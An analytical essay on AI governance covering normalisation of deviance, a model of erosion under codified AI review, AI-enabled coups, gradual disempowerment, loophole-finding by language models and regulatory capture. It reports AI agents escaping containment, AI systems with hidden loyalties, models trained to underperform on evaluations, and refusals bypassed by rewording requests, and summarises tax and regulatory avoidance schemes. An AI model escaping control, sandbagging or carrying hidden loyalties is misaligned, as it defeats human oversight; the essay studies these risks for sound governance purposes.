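The Boeing comparison is the closest, since in both cases a company judges whether its own product is safe enough. But the aviation regulator had the legal power to refuse certification, and over decades it came to trust Boeing instead of checking independently. Most AI developers never faced a regulator with comparable powers over a release. Oversight of these developers was weak from the start, so "erosion" is the wrong word for much of it, and the remedy is to build new oversight.

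The shuttle comparison has a similar problem, because NASA flew the same kind of seal repeatedly and could measure the damage, while an AI company releases a different model each time. A safe release is therefore even weaker evidence about the next one than a safe shuttle flight was. But it is also harder to say what counts as a deviation. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that a young technology has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline. Their argument is strongest where a company departs from a standard it has written for itself, such as a safety framework.

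Three Mile Island supports the argument least. The usual explanation is that accidents are unavoidable in systems so complex and tightly connected that small faults interact, and Barkett and colleagues offer theirs as a complement to it. The case shows convincingly that people make bad decisions about machines whose inner workings they cannot see, which is also true of AI models, but this is a point about opacity more than declining standards.

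All three cases also ended in disaster, so the sample leaves out organisations that cut corners for years and then corrected themselves. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the review collected studies that applied Vaughan's concept.

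Direct evidence from AI companies is ambiguous. Safety researchers have resigned in public and companies have revised their policies, which could mean that standards are declining or that the companies are learning. Barkett and colleagues also point to an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident was a warning sign, but the evidence of normalisation would be in how OpenAI treats the next one. AI developers also discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, though it is unclear how much that protects them.

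Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test. If companies are learning, their policies should change when new safety information arrives, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If they are normalising deviance, their policies should loosen after competitive events such as a rival's release. Anyone can check this against the published versions, although some changes will fit neither pattern. For example, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval after learning something about testing rather than about the danger of its models, and no rival prompted the change as far as the company's account goes.

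### When better procedures make erosion easier

Peterson's model describes conditions in which a natural response to drift (asking for clearer criteria, fuller records and the same test for everyone) makes things worse. The model concerns governments that use AI in administrative decisions and has three stages. First, lawmakers set safeguards. Agencies then decide how much of their work to put through AI-assisted review and how far to standardise it. Finally, a new executive, who may be an autocrat, takes office.

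Some of the executive's possible actions are clearly legal, some are clearly illegal, and many lie in between. The review process passes or flags each one, and Peterson calls the boundary between the two results the alignment surface. An autocrat can break the rules openly. Alternatively, officials can draft an ambiguous measure, see whether the review flags it, revise it and try again until it passes. Peterson calls this within-form erosion, and gives its chance of success as:

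p = 1 − exp(−μ), where μ = μ0 + ηxs

The chance that constraints on the executive fail by either route is:

F = 1 − (1 − F0) × exp(−μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the share of official decisions that go through AI-assisted review.
- s is codification, from 0 to 1, or how far the agency has turned its review into stable, repeatable criteria.
- μ0 is the vulnerability that would exist without standardised review.
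- η measures how much vulnerability standardised review adds, and better safeguards make it smaller.
- μ is the average number of successful within-form moves to expect in the period.
- p is the probability of at least one such move.
- F0 is the probability that open abuse succeeds.
- F is the probability of failure by either route, given that an autocrat has taken office.

If successful moves occur independently at an average of μ per period, the chance that none occurs in a period is exp(−μ), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −μ. Constraints survive only if no move succeeds and open abuse also fails, so the second formula multiplies exp(−μ) by (1 − F0).

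Suppose that μ0 = 0.05, η = 0.8 and x = 0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration. A reform raises codification from 0.5 to 0.9, and the better records halve the chance that open abuse succeeds:

| | Before: s = 0.5 | After: s = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open abuse succeeds (F0) | 20% | 10% |
| Expected within-form moves (μ) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Within-form erosion succeeds (p) | 22% | 34% |
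| Constraints fail either way (F) | 38% | 40% |

The reform did what its authors wanted, but total risk rose slightly because officials could learn the new criteria more easily.

Peterson also derives a threshold. An analyst chooses the highest acceptable value of p, written p̄, and p exceeds it once the scale x rises above:

(−ln(1 − p̄) − μ0) ÷ (ηs)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the limit is 25 percent, the critical scale is about 0.59 before the reform and 0.33 after it. The agency puts half of its decisions through the system both before and after the reform, so it goes from below the critical scale to above it without expanding the system.

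Codification doesn't always raise risk. Peterson assumes that early steps deter a lot of blatant abuse and that later steps deter less. Further codification becomes harmful when (1 − F0)ηx, which is what an autocrat gains from criteria that are easier to learn, is greater than the rate at which F0 falls as s rises, which is the deterrence still to be gained. If F0 follows Peterson's illustrative exponential decline and passes through 20 and 10 percent as in the table, the turning point comes at about s = 0.54, and nearly all of the reform lies beyond it.

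Safeguards can move the turning point, for example by limiting how many drafts officials can submit, separating those who review measures from those who carry them out, and reversing bad decisions quickly. If these safeguards halve η to 0.4, the same reform lowers total risk from 31 to 28 percent, and the turning point moves to about 0.88.

Peterson's main qualification is that codification combines auditability with standardisation. In the model, auditability only reduces risk, because it helps overseers trace and challenge a decision, while standardisation only increases risk, because it makes the criteria stable enough for insiders to learn. If the agency in the example had improved its records enough to cut F0 to 10 percent but left its criteria as easy to learn as before, total risk would have fallen from 38 to 30 percent. So the model is no argument against keeping records. For AI companies,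 it suggests giving overseers complete test results while varying the tests, so that a developer cannot adjust an AI model until it passes a familiar set of questions.

The model also helps explain why erosion can be hard to reverse. A budget crisis may push a government to expand AI-assisted review quickly. When the pressure passes, later governments will want to keep the useful parts, and rebuilding what the expansion replaced is expensive. Peterson shows that they may rationally stop rebuilding before risk falls back below the threshold.

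Peterson's model has not been tested against data. He predicts that, after a change of government, agencies with wider and more standardised AI review will take more actions that pass procedure but remain publicly contested. He assumes that codification helps insiders learn, so the mathematics cannot support that claim. Codification might also settle enough ambiguous cases to leave insiders with little to exploit, which Peterson shows could cancel the effect.

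The result also depends on how many successful moves an autocrat needs. Peterson's main version requires only one, which may be a short sequence of actions, but an appendix allows for more. If two separate successes are required, with the numbers above, within-form erosion still becomes more likely after the reform, rising from about 3 to 6 percent, but total risk falls from 22 to 16 percent. The reversal in the example therefore disappears, and much real erosion probably needs several successes.

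### AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment

Two threat models apply the same contrast to whole societies. Both start from rulers' dependence on other people, a constraint that no constitution fully spells out. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak documents and workers can strike. If AI systems do these people's work, rulers no longer need their cooperation.

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. The plotters might replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. They might build hidden loyalties into systems that other institutions then adopt, or keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons. Historically,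 a few battalions have been enough for a coup if the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

The seizure of power would be a direct attack, but the preparation for it could look like gradual erosion. In the report's fictional example, the head of a government AI project gradually replaces researchers with loyal AI systems, which then pass a secret loyalty on to each new generation. The military eventually deploys these systems, and nobody detects the secret loyalty until robots surround the White House, so a defender who waited for an open act would be far too late.

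Capabilities have advanced since the report. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model makes some routes to a coup more plausible, because fewer people would need to cooperate to cause targeted disruption. This seems reasonable, although disrupting a country is much easier than governing it afterwards.

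The main published objections come from readers' comments on the report, and they are more about what to do about coups than whether one could happen. One commenter suggests, without endorsing it, that a cynical leader could use safeguards as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies. This would be conversion, in the terms above, and is a good reason to ask who would appoint the overseers. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but argues that some, such as government oversight of a company, are beyond any one person's control.

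Another commenter questions whether preventing coups should be a priority. If a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI systems, and would also end the race that makes an AI takeover likely, preventing coups might do more harm than good. A fairly persuasive reply in the same discussion is that attempting an AI-enabled coup would itself create an opening for AI takeover, because the plotter would have to trust AI systems with the means to seize power and could hardly ask people hostile to the coup to supervise them. Some defences, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties, work against both dangers. It is less clear that every safeguard does, and the report's defenders agree that each needs separate assessment.

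Gradual disempowerment does not require anyone to plan it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work. Labour has received around 60 percent of American national income for more than a century. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, companies will replace people or lose to rivals that do. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will then have less reason to care what its citizens want. The paper compares it to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers.

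"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that losses of human influence would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion. Redistribution would help people who had lost their wages, but it would make them dependent on a state that needed them less than before. Elections and oversight boards might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and made most of the decisions. In the extreme case, people could no longer get basic necessities.

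*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. Owners of capital would still receive income from it. The leaders of a few governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers, if the technology does what its developers intend, and strong reasons to cooperate before they lost control. The notes estimate that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. That figure is a guess, but the objection identifies the weakest step in the paper. Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail why ordinary citizens would lose leverage but say much less about how the last powerful people would lose theirs.

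Replying to a related objection in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said that people might fail to solve collective problems even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative. Diplomats with advanced AI could perhaps stop an arms race, or they could find more sophisticated ways to threaten each other. The author was not certain which would happen, and there is little evidence either way.

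Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main force in history. They include feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it, and they leave out strikes, political movements and serious conflict. People may also act on what they expect AI to do long before it does it. This is a fair criticism of the steady slide that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It does less damage to the claim about incentives, because opposition could fail, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might not manage to coordinate. A threat model of erosion should still include the people who would resist and what they would need to succeed.

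The notes also suggest leaving much of this work until later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond with better tools. That time helps only if people notice the process while they still have the power to act. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they acknowledge there is often no outside reference point for how well a society serves its people. Measurements begun only after the trouble is obvious would also lack an earlier baseline.

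## Searching the rules for loopholes

Loopholes are easier to look for than erosion, which is hard to see without a record of how a rule used to work. A loophole is usually in the text from the day the rule takes effect, so an analyst can find it by reading the rule the way someone trying to get around it would.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier has argued for years that people can hack laws in much the same way as software. Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Tax Code* treats tax law as a set of algorithms that turn a year's finances into a tax bill, and distinguishes bugs from vulnerabilities. A bug is any mistake. For example, a typo in the 2017 American tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, which left some bereaved families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more, but nobody could profit from it. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can use, such as the "Double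 Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which arose from the way several countries' tax laws interacted. Tax lawyers call a vulnerability a loophole, and the plan for using it (the exploit, in software terms) a tax avoidance strategy.

In the release rule from earlier, a reference to the wrong appendix would be a bug. The failure to define "release" is a vulnerability, and a plan to run the dangerous model inside the company for a year is an exploit. Distinguishing vulnerabilities from exploits helps because one vulnerability can support many exploits, and banning one exploit leaves the others available.

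Laws take much longer to fix than software. Vendors can patch a program in days, but the carried interest loophole, an American tax break, has survived for decades because lobbyists defend it, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026). Agencies sometimes act faster than legislatures. When taxpayers tried to beat a new cap on deductions by paying their 2018 property taxes in 2017, the US tax authority ruled before the end of the year that this wouldn't work for most of them. If no authority reacts, the trick gradually becomes normal practice, which is one way a loophole turns into erosion.

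### Reading the EU AI Act as an opponent

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply this kind of reading to the EU AI Act. (Red-teaming means having people or machines play the opponent in order to find weaknesses.) They look for "avoision", a legal scholars' word for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and they keep a strategy only if it passes three tests:

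1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs contrary to the law's intent.
3. It is economically rational, for example because it costs less than complying.

The third test is easy to pass in theory. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing some AI systems into compliance can cost as much as €400,000, which gives companies a reason to avoid the Act's duties. They also have a reason to stay within the Act's wording, because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue.

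Yew and colleagues sort the strategies into three tiers by how much of the Act still applies to a company that uses them successfully. The Act does not apply at all to a company outside its scope. An exemption removes some or all of a company's duties, and moving to a less strict category only makes them lighter.

| Tier | Possible strategy under the AI Act | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | A company runs its AI outside the EU, has a person there make decisions from the output, and argues that EU customers receive only the person's decision | When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the definition |
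| Exemptions | A company organises commercial work as research, because the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research and development | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules |
| Categories | A company trains a large model and uses it to train a smaller one that stays below the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Chrysler designed a small vehicle for 2001 so that it would count as a light truck and face milder environmental requirements |

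These examples are based on the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), so companies currently gain less by avoiding that category. None of the three strategies in the table depends on those duties, but an analyst should check each one against the amended text before relying on it. Any list of loopholes needs the same check after an amendment, which can close some and open others.

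The precedents come from other fields because there was little record in 2025 of companies using these strategies against the AI Act. The strategies are hypotheses, and some look stronger than others. Using a human go-between is a fairly weak one. Yew and colleagues note that a recital, an introductory paragraph explaining the Act's purpose, extends the Act to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, precisely to prevent circumvention. They also suggest that a system that only advises people might not count as an AI system, since it takes no action itself. This seems doubtful because the Act's definition lists recommendations among the outputs it covers.

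The smaller model is more promising for the company, but it isn't enough alone. The Act also allows a model to qualify as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which evaluators may judge from benchmarks, so the company would also want to choose tests that make the model look unremarkable. Together the two moves may form a defeating set, though neither would work separately. Yew and colleagues also suggest that a developer might train a model to underperform on the tests, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions. But Volkswagen broke the law, so by their own first test the comparison suggests evasion, which is probably a matter for the enforcement authorities and outside the scope of a search for loopholes.

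The second test is the hardest to apply, because laws often have several purposes. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights and to encourage innovation. A company that publishes a model openly to gain the open-source exemption may be doing what legislators hoped for. This becomes avoision if the company withholds the documentation or safety tools that others would need to use the model. An analyst therefore has to name the purpose that a strategy defeats and show where the drafters stated it. Otherwise, the analyst may call a strategy contrary to intent because it conflicts with their own preferences.

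### A machine that finds loopholes without looking for them

Yew and colleagues found their strategies by reading, whereas Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used a language model to search for loopholes. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two are based on real rules with loopholes that authorities or companies later closed, including American rules on insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets. The researchers removed the fixes and kept them as an answer key. Another 20 are invented but realistic institutions in which the researchers planted loopholes. The last 20 move those same loopholes to settings such as a magical academy, so that the model can't rely on what it knows about real institutions.

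The model learns by reinforcement learning, a method of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. Its task is to score well under the rules, for example by reaching a destination as cheaply as possible, and each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches so far, and writes six plans. It does not see which actions the simulation recognises or how they change the outcome.
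2. A second language model acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions, estimates their consequences and calculates a score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. Any other valid plan earns 1 point if it beats the best score so far or 0.5 if it does not, plus up to 1 point for its rank among the six.
4. Training adjusts the model towards the plans that earned more than the average of their batch.
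5. The system writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the rules for the next round.

Ten rounds produce 60 plans. A language model then compares them with the answer key. Recall is the share of real patches for which at least one plan used the loophole that the patch closed. Precision is the share of plans that match a real patch. Liu and colleagues gave three other methods the same budget of 60 plans, and on the 32 real rule systems the results were:

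| Method | How it searches | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | Writes all 60 plans without any feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| IterPrompt | Sees the growing list of patches, but the model itself doesn't change | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| EvoPrompt | Combines and alters its higher-scoring plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning | Sees the patches and learns from the scores | 61.25% | 90.85% |

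Reinforcement learning did best, but simply asking the same model 60 times found more than half of the loopholes. Reinforcement learning lost its lead on the invented rules. EvoPrompt slightly beat it on the realistic ones (52.39 to 51.95 percent recall), and Best-of-N clearly beat it on the fictional ones (60.60 to 52.10 percent). Liu and colleagues plausibly explain that an invented system has one concentrated weakness, so there is little left to learn once a plan has found it. SocioHack is therefore better evidence that language models can stumble on loopholes than that one search method is superior.

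One plan for the airline rules, for example, recommends "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller gets off at a stopover because the longer journey is cheaper. It advises the traveller to take only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue to the final destination, and to keep frequent flyer accounts off such bookings because the airline could penalise those accounts. This plan alone matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key. It also recommends booking in a browser's incognito mode, which is familiar travel advice and suggests the model was at least partly repeating things it had read.

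Memorisation is a serious concern for the historical results, because Liu and colleagues collected these loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents that the model may well have trained on. In the drug patent system, the model's earliest patches matched a reform from 2003, the next ones a Supreme Court decision from 2013, and later ones bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the search can anticipate reforms, but a model that had read about the debate could produce the same sequence, and this is only one case. The fictional systems, such as the regulations of a magical academy, are the best available check because the model cannot have memorised them. It still found about half of the loopholes planted there. However, these loopholes may have been easier to find because they follow patterns well known from earlier research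 and another language model wrote most of the systems.

The simulator and the judge are also language models. Liu and colleagues had people check a sample of 100 judge decisions, and the judge matched the final human label on 93. Its mistakes included crediting plans that only did what a patch required. People also accepted about 90 percent of the simulator's translations of plans into actions. Neither check shows whether a plan would have worked in the real world. Liu and colleagues reasonably present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of economic damage.

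The precision figure also needs careful interpretation. A plan that exploits a genuine loophole nobody has yet closed counts against precision, because it matches nothing in the answer key. After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that 12.8 percent of the plans from reinforcement learning on the real rules had no match. Some of these may exploit genuine loopholes and others may be nonsense, and comparing them with the answer key can't show which are which.

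### Why patching does not settle down

To test whether the rules had a fixed number of loopholes that patching would eventually close, Liu and colleagues ran five of the real systems for 100 rounds instead of 10. The model kept finding new loopholes, including 65 in the airline rules and 64 in the drug patent rules. Many patches had prohibited the visible way of scoring points but not the underlying mechanism, so later plans could use the same exploit while complying with the patch's wording.

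Suppose, for example, that the drafters of the release rule discover the internal-use loophole and forbid the company to use an untested model internally for more than 30 days. On day 29, the company retrains the model slightly and calls it a new one. The drafters then define "new model", and the company moves the work to a subsidiary that the rule doesn't cover. Each patch is sensible, but each introduces a term (30 days, new model, company) that someone can work around. None of the patches addresses the underlying mechanism, which is that the company can benefit from a dangerous model before the safeguard exists.

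Harsher penalties did not help much either. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still rediscovered most of the loopholes. In a test on three of the systems, restraints on the training process reduced average recall from 0.70 to 0.57 at best.

Patching can still help. In most of the long runs the best score came early, so later exploits were usually less profitable. In four of the five systems the recorded pass rate for plans in the final round was zero, although a round has only six plans. An automated system wrote the patches, and a drafter who understood the mechanism might have done better. A defender of a rule may be content if the remaining loopholes are too expensive or unrewarding to use.

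### Harm without a gap in the text

Some strategies do harm by combining moves that the rules allow individually. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits between two software agents before an artificial judge. The agents choose from 13 moves, such as requesting documents, filing motions and offering to settle. In one sequence, an agent makes a series of moderate document requests and offers to settle between requests. Each request is valid, but the series does harm by raising the other side's costs. An AI developer could similarly object to each of a regulator's requests for information and appeal each decision until the model in question was out of date.

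The simulation is weaker evidence about how readily AI would discover such tactics. The most successful agent, which won about 74 percent of its cases (counting settlements as half a win), was rewarded in training for increasing its opponent's burden, so its use of these tactics is unsurprising. A simple hand-written program that lost most of its cases scored highest for exploitative behaviour. Badhe also writes that stricter sanctions reliably reduce this behaviour, but the reported average barely changes, from 24.6 at the lowest level of sanctions to 25.7 at the highest. Badhe's other suggestion, to make a party pay when it imposes disproportionate costs on its opponent, addresses the mechanism more directly.

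Research on tax adds two things to SocioHack, starting with an apparently new loophole. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave language models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, and asked for a strategy. In one answer, OpenAI's o1-preview combined a common trust fund, in which several parties pool investments, with a straddle, a pair of contracts where one gains what the other loses. The fund sells the losing contract while the taxpayer holds the largest share, so the taxpayer gets most of the tax loss. The other parties then add money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share. When the fund sells the winning contract later in the same tax year, most of the taxable gain goes to the others. A tax expert gave the strategy full marks, and the researchers found no earlier record of it.

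The second is a way to notice a loophole without knowing what it looks like. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) translated parts of several countries' law into computer code and had a program try many ways of organising the same multinational business. If the law treated equivalent businesses alike, they would all keep roughly the same profit after tax, but profits rose in sharp steps. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions behind the "Dutch sandwich" tax-avoidance scheme.

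The same comparison could work for AI rules. An analyst could describe one model, with the same users, as a research project, a general-purpose model and a foreign service, and then list the duties that follow from each description. If the duties fall sharply when only the description changes, there is probably a loophole. An analyst can check a short policy this way without software, but translating a statute into code is slow, and the people who do it have to choose an interpretation wherever the text is ambiguous, which may remove the ambiguity a lawyer would exploit.

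### Human or machine search

Human experts are scarce. Blair-Stanek and colleagues needed at least nine hours of an expert's time to write up and verify each of 36 known tax strategies, and many American tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Language models produce candidate strategies for almost nothing. In 2021, Schneier called AI hacking of legal systems mostly science fiction, but in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (2026), he thinks it is starting to happen.

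It makes sense to have a model propose loopholes and people check them. A small organisation doesn't need to train its own model, since the Best-of-N result suggests that asking a good model many times works fairly well. The wording of the request matters, though. The model in SocioHack often refused when researchers told it to hack the system, but almost never when they asked it to score well under the rules. Careful wording therefore helps an honest analyst, but it also means that refusals offer little protection against a dishonest one.

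Models are less reliable as checkers. When Liu and colleagues asked their model to review its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes it had found. In the tax study, an expert altered one step in each of the 36 strategies so that none could work. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 of the altered strategies as viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. Those models are well over a year old and current ones are probably better, but the test is worth copying. Anyone who uses a model to screen loopholes can include a few that can't work and check whether it rejects them.

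### Telling a real loophole from an implausible one

Tax lawyers distinguish between a viable strategy, which has a reasonable basis in the law, and a correct one, which would survive in court. A viable strategy may be enough to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses it. An AI company may also need only a viable strategy. If it earns most of its revenue from a model in the model's first year and a court takes three years to decide, a reading of the law that eventually loses could still be worth using.

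An analyst can test a candidate loophole by writing down the exact clause it relies on, then checking the definitions, the statement of purpose and the regulator's powers for anything that blocks it. The advice-only system in the AI Act does poorly on this check. The analyst then names a company that could use the loophole and estimates what it would gain after paying for the lawyers and the reorganisation. Finally, a second person should argue the regulator's side, and any candidate that still holds up is worth a drafter's time.

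Some loopholes matter more than others. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) summarises Sadler and Sherburn's criteria for the most serious kind. Such a loophole is a new discovery about the law, takes effect before any legal process can respond, comes from outside the legal system (unlike an executive order), could cause significant harm to society, and takes a long time to repair. Few candidates will meet all five criteria. How fast a loophole takes effect and how long it takes to repair are probably the most useful criteria for ranking loopholes in AI rules, because a company can release a model in a day.

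### Narrow rules or broad standards

A rule, such as the limit of 10²⁵ operations, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as "adequate safeguards", leaves someone to judge their conduct afterwards. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules generally cost more to write and standards cost more to apply.

A standard is harder to work around than a rule, because a word like "inadequate" sets no exact threshold that a model could be designed to stay just under. Yew and colleagues mention two attempts to exploit legal wording that failed because judges considered more than the literal text. Google argued that an Illinois privacy law didn't apply to its use of biometric data because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that the photographs came from Illinois residents. Several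 defendants in American patent cases unsuccessfully claimed an exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue.

Researchers have used language models to find a substantial number of previously unrecorded vulnerabilities in German law. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes their explanation that courts deal with most exploits through interpretation. The researchers worry that this will stop working if AI makes vulnerabilities easy to find. Their fear seems reasonable, because courts decide one case at a time.

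A standard also depends on who applies it. An independent court can use "adequate safeguards" to stop a scheme that no drafter foresaw, while a company that judges itself can use the same words to approve almost anything. Precise rules are better when a company judges itself, because outsiders can recognise a breach. Anthropic's three-day delay was a clear breach only because its policy had set a deadline. If the policy had called for "timely" testing, nobody could have said whether the company was late. But insiders can also learn precise criteria more easily, as in Peterson's model.

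Drafters can combine the two. American tax law has thousands of detailed rules, but since 2010 it has also included a general test that denies tax benefits to certain transactions with no real economic purpose beyond saving tax. The release rule could keep its numerical trigger and add that any arrangement counts as a release if its main effect is to gain the benefits of a release without the safeguard. That clause would cover the retrained model and the subsidiary without naming either, but someone outside the company would have to judge whether it applies. Yew and colleagues mostly recommend clearer definitions and more detailed technical specifications, along with independent risk assessments. SocioHack gives some reason to doubt that more detail will be enough, so the independent assessments may matter more.

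### Publishing or withholding findings

Software researchers commonly report a vulnerability to the vendor privately and publish it once a patch is available. This works less well for a statute that may take years to amend. Blair-Stanek and colleagues published five of their 36 tax strategies and gave all 36 to researchers at the US tax authority. The researchers in Germany published only vulnerabilities they thought would not cause serious harm if used. Liu and colleagues released their simulated systems but withheld detailed plans that someone could use against rules in force.

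The best time to search a rule for loopholes is before it takes effect, when the draft can still be changed and no one can exploit it yet. *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* (Schneier, Belfer Center, 2021) suggests testing new tax laws this way. It concedes that legislators might leave the loopholes in, but they would at least have to debate them. Existing laws are harder to protect because AI could find hundreds of loopholes in them at once, faster than any legislature could respond.

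For a rule already in force, whether to report a loophole privately or publish it depends on who can repair the rule and whether they want to. A regulator that can issue guidance within weeks should be told first, in private. A company that wrote its own safety policy can usually amend it even faster, but it may also benefit from the loophole, as the right-hand column of the constraint map would show. If the company does nothing within a reasonable time, publication is probably the only way to put pressure on it, and publishing reveals little because the company that could use the loophole already knows about it.

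## Testing whether the overseers can be captured

Reporting a loophole to a regulator helps only if the regulator wants to close it. Officials may hope for a job at the company they oversee, or have spent so long with its staff that they see problems as the company does. Economists have studied such capture since George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and firms want favours that only a government can grant, such as barriers to new competitors. A few firms with much at stake also organise more easily than millions of consumers who each lose a little.

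Later writers widened the idea. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) distinguishes a narrow sense, in which monopolies manipulate the agency that is supposed to control them, from a broad sense, which covers any special interest's influence on what a government does. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), James Kwak described how regulators can adopt an industry's views without being offered anything, because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles.

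A threat model should check four channels separately, because an overseer can be safe from one and exposed to another:

| Channel | How it can bend a decision | What an analyst can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money and jobs | Overseers hope for a grant, a contract or a well-paid post | Funding records, later employers, cooling-off periods |
| Dependence on information | The company chooses what overseers see | Whether they can demand data without its consent |
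| Shared outlook | Overseers trust people who resemble them | Previous jobs, friendships, shared offices |
| Agenda-setting | The company settles which questions overseers ask | Who writes the scope, and what it leaves out |

### What 17 interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States. They showed the experts a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

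| Form of influence | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence through researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or shaping what officials know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Donations and the "revolving door" between government and industry, which are closest to Stigler's account, did not make the list. Stigler expected established firms to seek strict rules that would keep newcomers out, whereas most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Some pointed to companies' efforts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU AI Act and to raise its computing thresholds so that the strictest duties would cover fewer models. Even so, most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

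The counts record how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how often companies use it or whether it has changed a decision. Someone at a think tank can watch companies set the agenda at public events but will rarely hear about a private job offer, so the counts probably favour visible channels. The prepared table may also have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through people they knew, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews don't include the companies' perspective.

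A deeper problem is that capture requires an outcome against the public interest, and the experts disagreed about what that interest was. They named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven.

### Lobbying and public comments

AI companies have spent heavily on influence since those interviews in early 2024. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Since the industry is divided, an analyst should ask which company would gain from steering a particular overseer.

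Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), searched news articles about major international AI events and identified 249 instances of what they consider capture mechanisms. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they sorted these mechanisms into 27 patterns, many of them familiar from the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The most common categories were attempts to shape how people talk and think about AI, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. Their study is good evidence that the tactics are widespread, but it doesn't establish how many of the 249 instances led to captured decisions, because a company can break copyright law without influencing anyone who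 oversees it, and news coverage rarely reveals whether a tactic worked.

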